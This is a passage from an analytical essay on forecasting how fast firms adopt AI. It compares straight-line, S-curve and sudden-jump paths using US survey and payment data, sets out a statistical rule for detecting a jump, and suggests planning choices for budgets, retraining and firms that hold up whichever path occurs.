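The first two rows use the same data and should count as one piece of evidence. With the ceiling at 100%, the rise in log-odds on any path equals the number of new adopters per non-adopter divided by the share that has already adopted. The number of new adopters per non-adopter is easier to explain to a budget committee, as it is how many of every 100 firms that don't use AI start within a year. Over the last three 12-week steps it was 1.3, 2.3 and 3.2, net of firms that stopped.

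Ramp's payment data provide a second series for the log-odds test. The share of its customers that paid for AI was 46.6% in December 2025, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives 55.9% for September 2026. The log-odds of that share rose at a rate of 0.50 a year, the same as in BTOS, even though Ramp's customers started from a level more than twice as high. A logistic path with a ceiling near 100% would produce equal slopes at different levels, with Ramp's customers nearly three years ahead. A 50% ceiling is impossible for that group because its share has already passed 50%. The match may still be a coincidence, because it rests on two Ramp readings and Ramp's customer base is not a fixed panel.

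Large firms offer the earliest test of a low ceiling. If their ceiling were 50%, the rise Willison charted would take their six-survey average to only about 45% by spring 2027 and 48% by October. If the rise followed a straight line, the average would reach about 56% by October. With an error of about 3 points on the October figure, a reading of 48% would favour the low ceiling over the straight line by about 50 to 1. The national figure for the same month would not help distinguish the two.

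Adoption among leading firms can't settle the national ceiling. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that AI use had reached 50–60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance by January 2026, but the national ceiling could still be 50% if most small firms never find a use for AI. That would matter less than it sounds for a forecast of output or jobs, because firms with 250 or more employees employ more than half of all workers.

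A shrinking lead also doesn't mean that a sector's adoption is levelling off. Kent Applied finds that the lead of health care and social assistance businesses over the national rate fell from 2.9 points to 1.8 in less than a year. The sector's own adoption was speeding up during that time, but other industries were catching up.

Firms' plans are weak evidence of AI use six months ahead. In the winter of 2025–26, they implied a rise of 4 points in half a year, almost exactly the pace of the straight line, but use has since risen faster. The share of firms with no plans to use AI is no better as evidence of a ceiling. Friesen (2026), in *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story*, reports that 52.7% of Canadian businesses have no such plans, which might suggest a ceiling of about 47%. But the share that does plan to use AI has more than doubled since 2024.

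Depth of use is the measure closest to output, but it takes the longest to separate a line from an S-curve. At 6% of work hours, both paths are nearly flat, and they are still only 1.3 percentage points apart in mid-2028. The measure is useful for detecting when firms start handing whole jobs to agents, because hours should then rise sharply while the share of firms using AI barely changes.

Independent series protect against false alarms. If each of two series has a 5% chance of showing a false break in any quarter, both will do so together in one quarter out of 400 on average. This only works while the series continue. The Canadian survey that Friesen covers was the last of its kind. BTOS has no results for three two-week periods in October and November 2025 because of the federal government shutdown, and the Census Bureau did not collect the data afterwards. A jump in those weeks would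 now be indistinguishable from the effect of the wording change that followed.

### Why productivity statistics come too late

Output data are unlikely to separate the shapes by 2027. Arnon's hump and an even split of the same 1.5% differ by only 0.06 points that year, while measured TFP growth in American business routinely moves by a percentage point or more from one year to the next because of recessions, changes in how hard firms use their equipment, and data revisions.

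With yearly noise of 1 point, it would take more than a thousand years of data to cut the error of an average to 0.03 points, which is half the gap between the two paths. Adding up several years hardly helps. By 2030, TFP is 0.75% above its path without AI under the even split and about 0.6% above it under Arnon's path, while five years of noise amounts to more than 2 points.

Experience with computers fits this arithmetic. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (2026) notes that economists took about 13 years to reach a consensus on the puzzle. The reorganisation costs that Syverson describes can also lower measured productivity in the early years.

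Productivity data can show after the fact whether a very large jump happened, but they can't distinguish a line from an S-curve within any planning horizon. If AI delivered Goldman Sachs' 15% gain in three years, labour productivity would grow about 5 percentage points a year faster, and a single year's figure would be far outside the usual range.

### Catching a jump after it starts

Forecasters can test a linear or logistic path against its predictions for particular dates, but a punctuated path makes no such predictions until the jump comes, so years without a jump are only weak evidence against it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a jump at some point in the next ten years, equally likely in each year. After three years without one, the chance of a jump in the remaining seven is still 23%.

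She can look for conditions that make a jump more likely. Briggs says his forecast would be wrong if firms built applications on top of AI models much faster than he expects. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Goldman Sachs that he expects slow adoption mainly because reliable, easy-to-use applications are lacking, except in coding. A ready-made agent that thousands of firms could install would remove that obstacle for many of them at once.

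Neil Thompson of MIT expects more warning. In the same report, he compares two ways AI could reach workers, a wave that crashes without notice and a tide that rises steadily, and says his research mostly finds the tide. AI gets gradually better across many tasks, so firms and workers can see it coming, though Thompson adds that steady improvement can also be fast. His evidence is about what AI can do, and firms can still adopt it all at once if their adoption thresholds are close together.

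Since nobody can date the jump in advance, the practical aim is to notice it quickly. A simple rule works on BTOS:

1. Subtract the result from six surveys earlier from each new result. This gives a 12-week rise.
2. Take the average of the previous six 12-week rises as normal.
3. If the new rise beats that average by more than 1.1 points in two surveys running, treat it as a possible jump.

The 1.1 points are a little under twice the error of the comparison, so perhaps one survey in 28 would cross the line by chance alone. Two crossings in a row should happen by chance only once in twenty years or more. Since May 2026, when there were first enough results, the rule would have had 14 chances to raise an alarm. The survey ending 6 September crossed the line, with a rise of 3.2 points against an average of 2.0. The next rise was 2.1 points, so there was no alarm.

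The delay depends on the size of the jump and on how long the bureau takes to publish, which was 18 days for the two weeks ending 4 October. If adoption jumped by 5 points overnight, the second crossing would be public five to seven weeks later. If adoption instead rose by 34 points over a year, as in the invented punctuated path, the alarm would come after about two months, when adoption had risen by roughly 5 points. A one-point jump would usually go unnoticed.

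The rule also misses small changes in slope. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two joined straight lines to the old BTOS series and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around late August 2024. That adds only 0.7 points to a 12-week rise, which is below the threshold. Poleg calls the break exploratory because the program chose its date by searching the data. Goldschlag, working from the same survey, put the acceleration at the start of 2025, about four months later, so analysts can disagree about the timing even in hindsight.

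An ordinary S-curve in its steep phase could also set off an alarm. The next 12 weeks should help to distinguish it from a one-off jump. After a jump, the 12-week rise returns to normal once both surveys in each comparison come after the jump, whereas on an S-curve it stays high. Before acting on an alarm, a forecaster should also rule out a survey artefact, as with any other turn in the curve.

A jump in adoption among large companies would hardly move the national rate, so it needs its own threshold. For firms with 250 or more employees, a single survey has an error of about 2.3 points, so the equivalent threshold is about 6.5 points. A jump in how much work firms hand to agents might not show up in either series. To detect that, a forecaster needs quarterly data on hours, and two consecutive readings take half a year.

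### A procedure for choosing

All of this works only if the forecaster commits herself before the results arrive. The following steps take an afternoon.

1. Choose one measure and write down its exact wording. For a forecast of firms, the BTOS rate will do. For a forecast of output, the share of work hours is better, though slower.
2. Write down what each path gives for the dates that matter, with an error. Name the readings used to fit the paths. State whether the test will use a single survey or an average of six, because an average ending in October 2027 will be about a point lower than that month's single result.
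3. Give each path a probability, and keep some for "none of these".
4. Set revision triggers in numbers.
5. Sort the decisions by whether they can wait.

The odds formula gives reasonable triggers for the October 2027 test. A single reading of 36.3% or more would shift the odds between the high ceiling and the line by at least 10 to 1 towards the high ceiling. A reading of 31.6% or less would shift them by at least 10 to 1 towards the line, but would leave the line and the low ceiling level with each other. Anything in between is a reason to keep the current forecast and wait another year. Even if the high ceiling is right, the reading has only about a one in five chance of reaching 36.3%, so the forecaster should expect to wait. A reading above that trigger would also fit a steeper straight line, so she should check the latest six-survey steps before dropping the line.

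When a trigger is met, the forecaster should revise the weights by a fixed amount. If the forecaster began with a third of the weight on each path and the October 2027 reading was 35%, the high-ceiling path would get about 59% and the other two about 20% each. A forecaster who skips this calculation may switch entirely to whichever curve matches the latest reading, then switch back a year later.

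Most decisions must be made before even the first trigger. For those, the forecaster can look for a choice that does tolerably well on every path. Such a choice exists for British public finances. The gain from AI by 2029 ranges from nothing, if adoption jumps late, to 30% of the decade's total, if it follows a straight line. A minister who counts on no gain from AI before 2030 gives up some room to spend if adoption follows the straight line, but does not miss the fiscal target if the gain comes later.

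Retraining is harder to plan because no single capacity suits all three adoption curves. If each of Goldman Sachs' 15 million displaced workers needed a place on a scheme, which overstates the need, equal steps would require 1.5 million places a year. BCG's S-curve would require 0.75 million in the first year and 2 million at the peak, and a two-year jump would require 7.5 million a year. A government could fund about 1.5 million places a year, expand gradually if adoption follows the S-curve, and pass a law now that releases extra money automatically when unemployment claims rise past a set level. Linking the money to claims would also cover job losses concentrated in a recession, which no adoption curve would predict.

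The choices that work for a firm on every adoption path are mostly the ones it can reverse. An annual software contract costs more per month than a five-year one but lets the firm respond to a jump or a stall. A firm that hires fewer trainees next year can hire more the year after. A firm that closes its training programme is betting on an early jump. If adoption follows the S-curve instead, the firm will be short of experienced staff in 2030, with most of the decade's adoption still to come.
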